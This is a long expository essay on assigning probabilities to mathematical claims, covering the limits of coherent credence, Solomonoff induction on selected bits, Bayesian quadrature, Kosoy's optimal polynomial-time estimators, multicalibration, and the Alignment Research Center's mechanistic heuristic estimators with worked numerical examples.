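Mercier and colleagues' proof that no arithmetical formula defines a probability function of Gaifman and Snir's kind assumes that every arithmetical truth gets probability 1. They also show that the Gaifman condition leads to the same result without that assumption. If theorems of Peano arithmetic get probability 1, probabilities add up in the usual way, and the Gaifman condition holds, then every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0.

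For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, a finite calculation proves that some even number is a counterexample, so the conjecture has probability 0. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so any finite number of instances together have probability 1, and the Gaifman condition then gives the conjecture probability 1. The twin prime conjecture, which claims that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n, takes one more step. The claim about each particular n has probability 0 or 1 by the same reasoning, so the Gaifman condition gives the claim about all n probability 0 or 1 too. Repeating this step covers sentences of any complexity. The argument also applies to the distribution of Hutter and colleagues after conditioning on the axioms of arithmetic. Their theorem about learning from instances remains correct, but a reasoner with this distribution already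 gives every sentence of pure arithmetic probability 0 or 1, so seeing instances cannot change its probabilities.

Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities were not definable. They proposed requiring definability only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", because these determine all the other probabilities. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic, which was to assign probabilities to complex mathematical hypotheses.

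They then drop the Gaifman condition and require only that theorems get probability 1. One can now build a distribution by going through all the sentences in a fixed order, accepting each one unless those already accepted refute it, and otherwise accepting its negation. The result is a complete theory that gives every sentence 0 or 1, and a weighted average of several such theories gives credences in between. For each sentence, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but it can never tell how close its current guess is. Conditional probabilities, which are ratios of these probabilities, have the same problem. Mercier and colleagues therefore consider these probabilities useless in practice. They compare them unfavourably with the large-sample methods of statistics, which also rely on limits but come with some guarantee about the speed of convergence.

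They also prove that no program can do better. Suppose a program could calculate such probabilities to any desired accuracy. We could go through the sentences one by one and choose either the sentence or its negation, using the program to find one that has a positive probability of being true along with everything chosen so far. At least one of the two must qualify, and a sufficiently accurate calculation will find one. This would give us a program that decides every sentence of arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. So no reasoner that a computer can run can be fully coherent.

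### Repairs that give up full coherence

Several authors have tried to keep Bayesian updating while weakening the demand for coherence. A good test of these repairs is whether they let checking instances raise belief in a conjecture. The formula for P(C | I) shows that this requires the reasoner to have credence below 1 in an instance until somebody checks it, and to recognise that the conjecture implies the instance.

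Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) requires credences to be coherent only over a limited stock of sentences and the proofs that stay inside it. Suppose the stock contains Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that 100 is the sum of two primes, but not the steps of the calculation that confirms the claim. Someone can then have credence 0.5 in the conjecture and 0.9 in the claim. Doing the calculation raises the credence in the conjecture to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. So the calculation can count as evidence for the conjecture, but whether it does depends on the choice of stock. If the stock had included the calculation from the start, the claim would have had credence 1, and checking it would not have changed the credence in the conjecture. Gaifman accepts that credences shift with context in this way.

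Paul Christiano took a similar approach in *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (2014), eight years before he and his co-authors defined heuristic estimators. To make a workable algorithm possible, he relaxes logical consistency and requires a reasoner to respect only a limited set of relations between sentences, for example that the probability of φ equals that of "φ and ψ" plus that of "φ and not ψ". He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so a number on a calculator's display can be evidence about arithmetic. Here too, checking an instance raises the conjecture's probability, as long as the link between them is one of the relations the algorithm enforces.

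In 1983, Garber proposed treating entailments as unknown facts. "T entails e" becomes a basic sentence with its own credence, like "it will rain tomorrow". The only restriction is that if T is true and T entails e, then e must be true too. Garber proved that a coherent set of credences can satisfy this restriction and still leave the entailments uncertain, as his explanation of Einstein's growing confidence requires.

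In the test case, someone who learns that the axioms entail the claim about 100 becomes certain of that claim. This can raise their credence in the conjecture only if they also accept that the conjecture entails the claim, which on this account is another fact to learn. Even then, the theorem shows only that a rational person's credence can rise, not that it must. Garber's reasoner also still recognises at once whatever follows by the rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone. One can rewrite any calculation of fixed length as an enormous formula of that kind, so the reasoner would know the far digits of π if asked in this form.

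The remaining repairs add possible cases. Hacking suggested in 1967 that a state of affairs is possible for a person if that person has not ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. Later writers call the logically impossible cases impossible worlds. With these included, the far digit of π has ten possible values instead of one, and a credence of a tenth in each is coherent in the new sense. Richard Pettigrew developed Hacking's idea in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2021), which covers the credences a logically ignorant person may hold, how they should change when the person learns a logical fact, and when such ignorance is irrational. He still holds that ideal reasoners with no limits on computation or storage are required to be logically omniscient.

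An account that allows too many impossible worlds can fail the test. Suppose someone has credence 0.2 that a conjecture and its instance at 100 are both true, 0.2 that the conjecture is true and the instance false, 0.5 that only the instance is true, and 0.1 that neither is. Their credence in the conjecture is 40%. Checking 100 and finding that the instance holds lowers it to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, when it should rise. If they first rule out the cases in which the conjecture is true and its instance false, their credence in the conjecture starts at 25%, and the same check raises it to 29%. As a minimal rule for further work along these lines, Mercier and colleagues suggest that anyone who has learned both A and "A implies B" should be certain of B.

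So each repair allows instances to count as evidence, but how much they count depends on the starting credences, which the repairs barely constrain. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.999999 in each unchecked instance will learn very little from checking a thousand of them. None of the repairs guarantees that credence in a true conjecture will approach 1, either.

### Rules that hold only at some positions

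One could also set logic aside, write the answers to a long list of mathematical questions as a string of bits, and use Bayesian updating to look for patterns in it. The most general method for this is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It gives every program that prints bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length, so that shorter programs count for more, and predicts the next bit from the programs whose output matches the bits so far. If the bits come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

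A list of mathematical questions may well contain a family that follows a simple rule, scattered among others that follow no computable rule. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied the simplest case of this kind, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. They proved that for some of these sequences, even though the rule for the even bits is easy to learn, the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the correct even bit does not converge to 1.

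The cause is that some programs halt or run forever without printing another bit. Their weight goes to neither 0 nor 1, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to less than 1. Lattimore and colleagues build a string by repeatedly waiting until one possible next bit gets more than some tiny weight, then adding the opposite bit. The process ends at a string after which both continuations have almost no weight. The string itself has much more weight, because a short program can construct the string, print it and then print nothing else. Lattimore and colleagues join many such strings and double every bit, which makes the rule hold. At infinitely many even positions, a substantial share of the weight then belongs to programs that print nothing further.

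This failure is limited. The correct even bit always keeps at least some fixed minimum probability, and the lost probability does not go to the wrong bit. The failure also occurs only when the odd bits are specially chosen. If they were fair coin tosses, the whole sequence would come from a computable distribution and the predictions would converge. A simple remedy is to divide the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. Lattimore and colleagues proved that this normalised version learns every rule of this kind, provided that a program can always work out whether the rule applies to the next bit and what it predicts.

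Their proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they could not find a public version of it, and they give their own proof, with rates of convergence. Over the positions that the rule covers, the sum of the squared errors is finite, but the bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. The sum of the errors themselves can grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also suspect that the unnormalised version fails for some choices of universal mixture and not for others.

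The difficulty arises because each hypothesis in the mixture has to predict the whole sequence. If no program can predict the odd bits well, a hypothesis that contains the rule for the even bits may still lose its weight through bad guesses at the odd ones. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) removes this obstacle by letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own forecasts. One hypothesis can then follow the rule at the even positions and copy the predictor's forecasts at the odd ones, so it neither gains nor loses against the predictor there. The predictor can do only a limited amount worse than any hypothesis in its class, so its forecasts for the even bits must converge to the correct ones. This also works for rules that specify only a probability, or a range of probabilities, for the next bit. The method requires a reflective oracle, an idealised device that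 answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. A computer can only approximate this oracle in the limit.

A market achieves something similar without the oracle, because a trader doesn't have to bet on everything. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an even bit matches the bit before it, and such tickets sell for 90 cents or less infinitely often. A trader who buys one ticket at a time, waiting for each to pay out before buying the next, makes at least 10 cents on each and never risks more than 90 cents, without betting on the odd bits at all. A logical inductor's prices must not let any efficient trader make unlimited profits at limited risk, so the price of these tickets has to rise towards $1, provided that proofs eventually settle each bet.

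## Estimating the result of a computation without finishing it

A bet that 7,614,829 is prime can be settled in a known time, because a program can test the number directly. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet that no odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. If there is no such number, no search will confirm it. A bet on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is worse still, because the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, uses these three cases to argue for assigning probabilities to questions that a computation would answer, rather than to the sentences of a logic. This excludes many of the conjectures that interest mathematicians, but it ensures that there is always a right answer with which to compare an estimate.

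### A prior over functions

Mathematicians and statisticians have worked this way on integrals for decades. The integral of a function f from 0 to 1 is its average height over that interval. When f is slow to calculate, a computer can calculate only a few of its values and has to estimate the rest. Standard software returns a single number, and *Probabilistic Integration* (2015) points out that users then tend to neglect its error. Probabilistic numerics treats such problems as statistical inference, so the answer comes with a measure of its uncertainty. *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the idea to separate work by Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s.

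The version for integrals is called Bayesian quadrature. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) describes four steps: choose a prior over the functions that f might be, evaluate f at a few points, update the prior by Bayes' rule, and estimate the integral from the posterior. The prior is usually a Gaussian process, under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function k(x, x′) determines how closely the values at x and x′ tend to agree, and therefore how smooth a typical function is.

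The reasoner may well have a formula for f, which already determines the integral, but the calculation uses only the values of f found so far. Many curves pass through those values, so the reasoner can divide credence among them, and the problem of logical omniscience does not arise.

A simple prior for f is Brownian motion, in which f(0) = 0 and the change in f over a gap of length h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h, independent of its changes over non-overlapping gaps. Suppose that f(x) = x², whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3. Before any evaluation, the estimate of the integral is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.58. Evaluating f(1) = 1 moves the estimate to 0.5 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.29. Evaluating f(1/2) = 0.25 as well gives an estimate of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.144.

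These estimates follow the trapezoid rule that students learn in school. Between two known values the average Brownian path is a straight line, and the area under the line is a trapezoid. With the three points 0, 1/2 and 1, the two trapezoids add up to

1/2 × (0 + 0.25)/2 + 1/2 × (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.0625 + 0.3125 = 0.375.

Let s and t be positions in a gap of length h, measured from its left end. Given the path's values at both ends, its deviations at s and t from the straight line joining them have covariance min(s, t) − st/h. Integrating this over all pairs of positions in the gap gives the variance of the area, h³/3 − h³/4 = h³/12. Given the known values, the areas over different gaps are independent, so their variances add. Two gaps of length 1/2 contribute 1/96 each, for a total variance of 1/48 and a standard deviation of about 0.144.

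### How far to trust the error bar

The variance depends on the gaps between the evaluation points, not on the function's values. If f(x) is 10x² instead of x², the standard deviation is still 0.144, but the estimate of 3.75 misses the true value by 0.42, or nearly three standard deviations, because the function varies more than the prior implies.

The stated uncertainty can also be much too high. With 100 equal gaps, the trapezoid rule's error for x² is about 0.000017, but the standard deviation is 0.0029, some 170 times larger, because Brownian paths are jagged at every scale and x² is smooth. Someone who expects a smooth function might prefer a prior over polynomials of degree 2 or less. Three evaluations determine such a polynomial, so the variance is then 0. At the points 0, 1/2 and 1 this prior gives Simpson's rule, which is exact for x². For x⁴ it gives 0.208 when the true value is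 0.2, and the variance is still 0.

The user supplies the prior by choosing a covariance function, and the error bar is only as reliable as that choice. Mahsereci and Karvonen (2026), in *Bayesian Quadrature*, consider some mismatch between prior and function inevitable outside toy examples. Users often pick a family of covariance functions and estimate its scale from the evaluations. A new evaluation can never increase the variance under a fixed prior, but it can when the scale is also being estimated, for example if it reveals that the function is rougher than it had seemed.

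The standard deviation is also useful without any belief in the prior. Mahsereci and Karvonen explain that it equals the largest error the rule can make on any function of size 1, where the covariance function defines size. For the Brownian prior, the size of f is the square root of its average squared slope. The slope of x² is 2x, which gives a size of 1.15, so the error cannot exceed 1.15 × 0.144, or 0.17. The actual error is 0.04. A bound on the slope of f therefore guarantees a bound on the error. This guarantee does not apply to typical draws from the prior, because Brownian paths are too jagged to have a finite size.

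Mahsereci and Karvonen, who describe their survey as the first comprehensive treatment of the method, also discuss its limits. With N evaluations, the user has to solve a system of N linear equations. The user also needs the integrals of the covariance function, so estimating one integral may require first calculating others. They do not expect the method will ever be as general as Monte Carlo estimation, which averages f at random points and assumes almost nothing about f. They also find usable software scarce.

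A Gaussian process also cannot represent the fact that a function is never negative, so it assigns some probability to impossible values of the integral. Cumulant propagation has similar trouble with squares. One can instead model f as the square or the exponential of a Gaussian process, but then the updated distribution generally has no exact formula, and the user has to approximate it.

The longer-term aim is to carry uncertainty through a chain of calculations, much as covariance propagation carries it from gate to gate. Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, gave general conditions under which such methods are well defined and extended the theory to chains of calculations. *ProbNum* (2021) presents a software library for the field as an initial step towards that aim.

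### Estimators that no efficient rival beats

Kosoy's theory uses no prior over the answers. In its opening example, a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers 10 to 1 against the number being prime. Testing whether it is prime takes too much mental arithmetic, but 2, 3 and 5 clearly do not divide it. A random number of this size is prime with probability 1/ln 7,614,829, or about 0.063. Ruling out the three factors multiplies this by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, which gives about 24%. (Kosoy rounds the first figure to 0.06 and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1 in 11. In fact 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses.

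The coherent credence was 0, but 24% was a good estimate in another sense. About 24% of the numbers of this size with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so someone who used the method on many number plates would be well calibrated. This depends on how the number was chosen. If the friend had picked a plate that he knew to be composite, 24% would have been a poor estimate, but Kosoy's story is set up to make this unlikely.

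The formal theory makes the source of the questions part of the problem. A problem consists of a probability distribution over questions for each size k, such as the numbers with k digits, and a function f that gives the right answer to each question. An estimator P is a program that returns a number for each question x and whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. P is optimal if, for every other such program Q,

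E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is a margin that shrinks as k grows. In the strictest version, ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any power of k.

Squared error is a sensible measure because answering with the true frequency minimises it. If 24% of the numbers are prime and an estimator cannot tell which, answering 0.24 every time gives an average squared error of 0.18. Answering 0 gives 0.24, and answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

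Kosoy admits in a footnote that the number plate example does not strictly fit this theory. A known program tests whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would return nearly exact answers. The example works only for weaker estimators, such as people who can check divisibility by just a few small primes.

### Errors that no test can predict

Suppose another estimator also checks divisibility by 7. It gives 0 to the multiples of 7 and raises the estimate for the other numbers by a factor of 7/6, to about 28%. The average squared error falls from 0.181 to 0.171, so the first estimator was not optimal.

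The first estimator's errors were also predictable. Let S be a test that returns 1 for multiples of 7 and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 0.24 too high on every multiple of 7, and these make up a seventh of the numbers, so the average of (P − f) × S is about 0.034. Kosoy's second condition requires this average to be within a small margin of 0 for every efficient test S with bounded outputs. The test may use both the question and the estimate, so the errors must be nearly uncorrelated with anything an efficient program can calculate from them.

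The two conditions are nearly equivalent. Suppose the average of (P − f) × S is c. Replacing P with P − tS changes the average squared error by t²E[S²] − 2tc, and choosing t = c/E[S²] lowers it by c²/E[S²]. In the example t is 0.24, so the correction sets the estimate for every multiple of 7 to 0, and the error falls by 0.008. The rest of the rival's gain comes from raising the other estimates. If no efficient rival can lower the average squared error by more than ε, then c² is at most ε × E[S²], so c is at most √ε for a test with outputs between −1 and 1. A bound of 0.0001 on the improvement in squared error therefore guarantees only a bound of 0.01 on c.

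The argument in the other direction loses no square root. For any rival Q,

(Q − f)² = (P − f)² + (Q − P)² + 2(Q − P)(P − f).

Q − P is an efficient test, so the last term averages to almost 0. The middle term is never negative, so Q's error is at least as large as P's, up to the margin.

Several familiar properties of probability follow. Taking S to be the test "the estimate lies between 20% and 30%" gives calibration, meaning that if such questions are not too rare, the share of them whose answer is yes is in or near that range. If two estimators meet the second condition, their sum meets it for the sum of the two quantities. The same holds for products when, in a precise sense, knowing one answer does not help an efficient program find the other. Christiano and colleagues had to require linearity and a multiplication rule of heuristic estimators, whereas here they are theorems about accuracy.

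### When an optimal estimator exists

To show that a particular estimator is optimal, one has to prove that no efficient program does better, and such proofs are hard to find. Kosoy gives an example from cryptography, using a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone applies the function to a secret string of bits, then publishes the result and a random selection of positions in the string. The question is whether the secret has an odd number of 1s at those positions. If no two secrets give the same result, the published information determines the answer. Still, on the standard assumption that one-way functions of this kind exist, a theorem of Goldreich and Levin implies that no efficient program can guess the answer noticeably better than a coin toss. The constant estimate of 1/2 is therefore an optimal credence for an efficient program, even though the answer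 is already logically determined.

Kosoy also proves two general existence theorems. In the first, the estimator receives advice, a short string that depends on the size of the questions and the time available but not on the particular question. With advice whose length grows only logarithmically, every problem has an optimal estimator, since the advice can be the best short program for that size and time limit. But we may be unable to find this program, and for some problems no computer can find it.

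The second theorem covers problems whose questions are easy to generate together with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are right on average. The cryptographic problem is one of these, because whoever chooses the secret can work out the answer at once. The estimator generates sample questions, runs every short program on all of them, picks the program with the smallest squared error and applies it to the real question. The estimator needs no advice if the procedure that generates the samples needs none.

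The running time is polynomial but hardly practical. With a limit of about a million steps per program, the construction uses 160,000 samples and tries about two million programs, so it needs more than 300 billion runs to select a program at most 20 bits long. Both theorems also use a margin that has to be small only on a weighted average over time limits. This is loose enough that a problem counts as fully solved even if solving it takes somewhat more than polynomial time.

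Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the question of size k is whether the 10ᵏ-th decimal digit of π is a 7, so that there is only one question of each size. For every k, either the estimator that always answers 0 or the one that always answers 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator's error can exceed the error of either one by no more than the margin, so it must shrink to 0, which requires finding the digits. Always answering 10% is not optimal, because the squared error is 0.01 when the digit is not a 7 and 0.81 when it is. Nobody knows how to compute these digits in time polynomial in k, and unless that is possible, the problem has no optimal estimator. Kosoy's argument applies to any family in which all questions of the same size have the same answer.

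On this account, an intermediate credence requires a distribution that mixes questions with different answers, and the person who poses the problem has to supply it. This is a serious restriction, because ordinary intuition easily assigns a 10% probability to a single far digit of π being 7. The question can instead be about a random position between the 10ᵏ-th and the 10ᵏ⁺¹-th. Answering 10% is then optimal if about a tenth of those digits are 7s and no efficient program can tell which positions hold them, though neither condition has been proved.

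The choice matters little for large groups of questions, because any two estimators that meet the second condition for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average. An optimal estimator also remains optimal if someone reweights the questions by a rule that an efficient program can calculate. But the margin grows as the favoured questions get rarer. It is a thousand times larger if we narrow the distribution to a thousandth of the questions, and the theory guarantees nothing for a single number plate.

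An optimal estimator exists for the hardest problems in a class related to NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check) when the advice has logarithmic length, but probably not when there is no advice. Kosoy left open whether one exists when the advice has a fixed length.

### Predictors that pass a chosen set of tests

Kosoy's second condition closely resembles multicalibration, which comes from research on predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. A predictor can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about a particular group. For example, the 24% estimate for number plates is calibrated over all numbers without a factor of 2, 3 or 5, but none of the multiples of 7 among them is prime. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017)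 shows that, for any true probabilities and any collection of large groups, some multicalibrated predictor is only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) states the goal in terms of tests. A test takes an individual and an outcome, and either accepts or rejects. The outcome is either the real one or a random draw using the predicted probability. The predictor succeeds if, for every test in a chosen class, the two acceptance rates differ by at most a margin ε. For example, a test might accept a number if it is a multiple of 7 and the outcome is "prime". With real outcomes, this test never accepts a seven-digit number. With outcomes drawn from the 24% estimate, it accepts about 3.4% of the time, so the estimate passes with a margin of 5% but not 1%.

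The figure of 0.034 is the same as in Kosoy's condition, and this follows from a line of algebra. Let p* be the true probability and p the predicted one, and let A(i, o) be 1 if the test accepts individual i with outcome o and 0 otherwise. The two acceptance rates differ by the average of (p* − p) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)), so a predictor passes the test exactly when its errors are nearly uncorrelated with A(i, 1) − A(i, 0). For a mathematical question, p* is 0 or 1, and the condition becomes Kosoy's, except that it uses a fixed class of tests instead of all efficient programs and a fixed margin instead of a shrinking one.

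If the class contains every efficient test, even a very sceptical scientist could not refute the predictor by observation. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes a class of tests fixed in advance and individuals drawn from a population distribution. In practice, therefore, whoever sets up the prediction problem has to supply both the tests and the distribution, and a predictor that passes may still fail a test outside the class.

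## Explaining one behaviour versus predicting many cases

Kosoy's optimal estimators, like predictors that pass a set of tests, succeed by being right on average over many questions, and they need no reason for any particular answer. Christiano and colleagues instead want a heuristic estimator to base its estimate on the reasons why a particular quantity has its value. Those reasons can be worth finding even when the value is already known.

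Suppose someone runs a circuit C on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. The Monte Carlo estimate is 1, which is strong evidence that C almost always outputs 1. If C output 0 on even 1% of inputs, a run of 1,000 ones would happen about once in 23,000 attempts. Christiano and colleagues accept that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because the argument might miss an unnoticed relation. But the 1,000 runs do not show why C outputs 1. A short proof would, and a reader could use it to work out how to change C without affecting the result.

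Proofs also bring certainty, but Christiano and colleagues treat that as separate from explanation, so a heuristic argument might explain a fact without making it certain. They think that if the twin prime conjecture is true, it is probably true because of the rough argument about the density of the primes, and there may be no deeper fact to find. They add that a statement can have more than one sufficient explanation. For example, "A or B" has two when A and B are both true.

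### Forward and backward reasoning

Christiano and colleagues explain the difference between deduction and induction by analogy with a causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being badly set. A badly set machine makes half of its bolts faulty, and a well-set one makes 1% faulty. Reasoning forward from causes to effects, we get a chance of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 5.9%, that the first bolt is faulty. If it is, we can reason backward with Bayes' rule to an 85% chance that the machine is badly set, and then forward again to a 43% chance that the next bolt is faulty.

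A circuit's definition logically fixes facts about its structure, and these determine the output on each input. Monte Carlo estimation starts from the outputs on sampled inputs. If most of them are 1, some fact about the circuit presumably causes this, and the estimate relies on the same fact applying to untested inputs, without identifying it. This is an inductive update. A deductive estimator works only forward, from the definition to the structure to the outputs.

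Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to need both induction and deduction. They concentrate on deduction because researchers have already written a great deal about inductive inference, while many simple and convincing deductive arguments still have no formal treatment. They doubt that any simple theory covers all reasoning about uncertain quantities, and think the deductive part is more likely to follow general rules, as logic does.

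### A sum with 2²⁵⁶ terms

The two kinds of reasoning can give very different answers from the same calculation. Suppose we want the sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, each hard to calculate, and we estimate each term as 0. We then calculate 1,000 terms chosen at random, and all of them are 7.

A deductive estimator raises its estimate for each of those terms from 0 to 7 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its estimate for the sum rises from 0 to 7,000, so its estimate for the average term is about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁴. An inductive reasoner concludes that nearly all the terms are 7, so the sum is about 7 × 2²⁵⁶ and the average term is about 7.

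How much each 7 changes the inductive estimate depends on what the reasoner expected of the terms and how many it has already seen. The first few sevens change it a lot, and the thousandth hardly at all. Each 7 adds exactly 7 to the deductive estimate, or would add 0.5 if the earlier estimate for each term had been 6.5. The deductive estimate also doesn't depend on how the terms were chosen. If someone had searched for sevens and handed over 1,000 of them, it would still be 7,000, but an inductive reasoner who knew about the search would learn very little about the other terms.

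For anyone who just wants the sum, the inductive answer is clearly better, and the deductive one looks absurd. The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety research organisation that produced the 2022 paper, defends the deductive answer in later work. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a similar example, in which a function outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that an estimator checks. If the earlier estimate was 0 and there are 2ⁿ inputs, the deductive estimate for the average output should be 100/2ⁿ. The center's researchers believe that if the function always outputs 1, a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should return 1 only when given that explanation.

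This makes sense if the estimate is meant to measure how much of the behaviour we have explained. An estimator that accepted the samples as evidence would return about 7 for the average term whether or not anyone had found a reason, so its answer would not help us tell whether an explanation was complete.

Sampling can also fail, because it can miss rare terms that are large enough to change the average. If one term in a million were a billion and the rest were 7, the average would be about 1,007, but a random sample of 1,000 terms would contain only 7s 99.9% of the time.

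### Obfuscated circuits

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how it produces them. Monte Carlo estimation works just as well on the obfuscated program, because it only needs to run it, but Christiano and colleagues argue that nobody can efficiently prove that an obfuscated circuit always outputs 1. Their argument assumes that a strong form of obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe. With this form, if two circuits always give the same outputs, no efficient program can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

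Suppose C always outputs 1. We make a second circuit, C′, using a one-way function g and a target value that g produces from exactly one bit string. C′ puts a 0 in front of its input and applies g. If the result is the target, C′ outputs 0. Otherwise, it outputs whatever C does.

If the string that produces the target starts with a 1, no input to C′ ever produces it, so C′ has the same outputs as C. If the string starts with a 0, C′ outputs 0 on exactly one input. Nobody can tell which case holds without reversing g. In the first case, nobody can tell obfuscated C from obfuscated C′. The same must be true in the second case, because otherwise telling them apart would reveal how the string starts. But a method for proving that obfuscated C always outputs 1 could be used to tell them apart in the second case, because no such proof exists for a circuit that outputs 0 on some input.

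Christiano and colleagues see this as an extreme case of a more general pattern, in which proving a fact about a circuit requires us to identify its important structure, while sampling does not reveal that structure. Their argument covers only proofs about every input, so it does not rule out a heuristic argument that an obfuscated circuit outputs 1 on nearly all inputs.

### Why banning randomness does not help

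Monte Carlo estimates use random numbers and proofs do not, but Christiano and colleagues argue that avoiding random choices is not enough to make an estimator deductive. For example, we can estimate how often a circuit C outputs 1 by averaging its outputs on f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(k), where f is a fixed function whose outputs look random. This method makes no random choices, and cryptographers strongly believe that for a suitable f the average converges to the right value for every circuit. But it explains no more about why C outputs 1 than random sampling does.

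The definition also rules out estimators that it should allow. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want to estimate the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). We presume that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and that the values are unrelated, so our first estimate is 0. We then calculate λ for 1,000 numbers chosen at random. Say 520 give +1 and 480 give −1, so the values sum to 40.

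A sampling estimator and a deductive estimator both choose the numbers at random. The sampling estimator divides the total by 1,000 and returns 0.04. The deductive estimator divides it by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000004, because it does not treat the numbers checked as evidence about the rest. The deductive answer is far closer in this case, since mathematicians have proved that λ is +1 about half of the time.

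The center now calls such estimators "mechanistic", and its working rule is that they must never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a system as well as the whole. For example, if two neurons in a network rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume they do so in general.

### Scoring an explanation

We can always prove that a circuit outputs 1 on every input by running it on every input. Christiano and colleagues count this as a valid deductive argument and even as an explanation, but a bad one. To express how bad, they suggest scoring an argument π for a claim φ by

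log G(φ | π) − |π|,

where G(φ | π) is the estimator's probability for φ and |π| is the argument's length. The score is higher when the argument makes the claim look likely and when it is short.

Suppose a circuit has 10 input bits, and so 1,024 possible inputs. Logarithms are to base 2, and each step of an argument counts as one unit of length. With no argument, an estimator that treats every output as a separate coin toss gives the claim a probability of 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, so the score is −1,024. An exhaustive check raises the probability to 1, whose logarithm is 0, but it takes 1,024 steps, so the score is again −1,024. The check proves the claim but doesn't explain the apparent coincidence, because its 1,024 separate steps all just happen to work out.

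A 40-step proof would score −40. An incomplete argument can also do well. For example, a 20-step argument that only the first five bits affect the output would leave 32 cases to explain. This would raise the probability to 2⁻³² and give a score of −32 − 20 = −52.

The score resembles a Bayesian's rating of a hypothesis, which adds the logarithm of its prior probability to the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. The argument's length takes the place of the prior, so a long argument is treated like a hypothesis with a low prior. Christiano and colleagues do not think this exact formula is right, because it counts every step as a coincidence, and many steps in a long routine calculation could hardly have come out otherwise. They have no better formula, and even this one assumes a good estimator.

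### An objection and the reply

Nobody has precisely defined the difference between deduction and induction, which is an obvious objection to building a theory on it. A Monte Carlo estimator is an efficient program that returns a best guess, so it fits the 2022 definition of a heuristic estimator, and we cannot exclude it without stating formally what is wrong with it.

Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no definition, but reply that the distinction can still guide which informal arguments they formalise and which algorithms they look for. Philosophers disagree about when a proof explains anything, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that a proof is more like an explanation than a Monte Carlo estimate is.

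The same gap appears in the matching sampling principle, which the Alignment Research Center conjectured in 2025. According to the principle, every type of neural network has a mechanistic estimator that can do at least as well as sampling. For each network of that type, some explanation no longer than roughly the list of its weights lets the estimator match sampling's accuracy in about the same time. For example, if the estimator has time for 10,000 runs of the network, its squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance of the outputs. The principle would be trivial if the estimator didn't have to be mechanistic, because it could simply sample.

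The simplest form of the principle has another loophole, because the explanation could just state the average output. The center closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many questions about the same network, and by judging the estimator on its average error over randomly chosen questions.

An example shows why an estimator might keep up with sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but a rough argument suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share inputs, which an argument can show. Another is that only the first 10 bits matter and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1. No argument explains why the number is 502, but an argument can show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact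 answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the remaining combinations give a 1. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, against 0.00049 for 512 random runs, provided the outputs behave like coin tosses.

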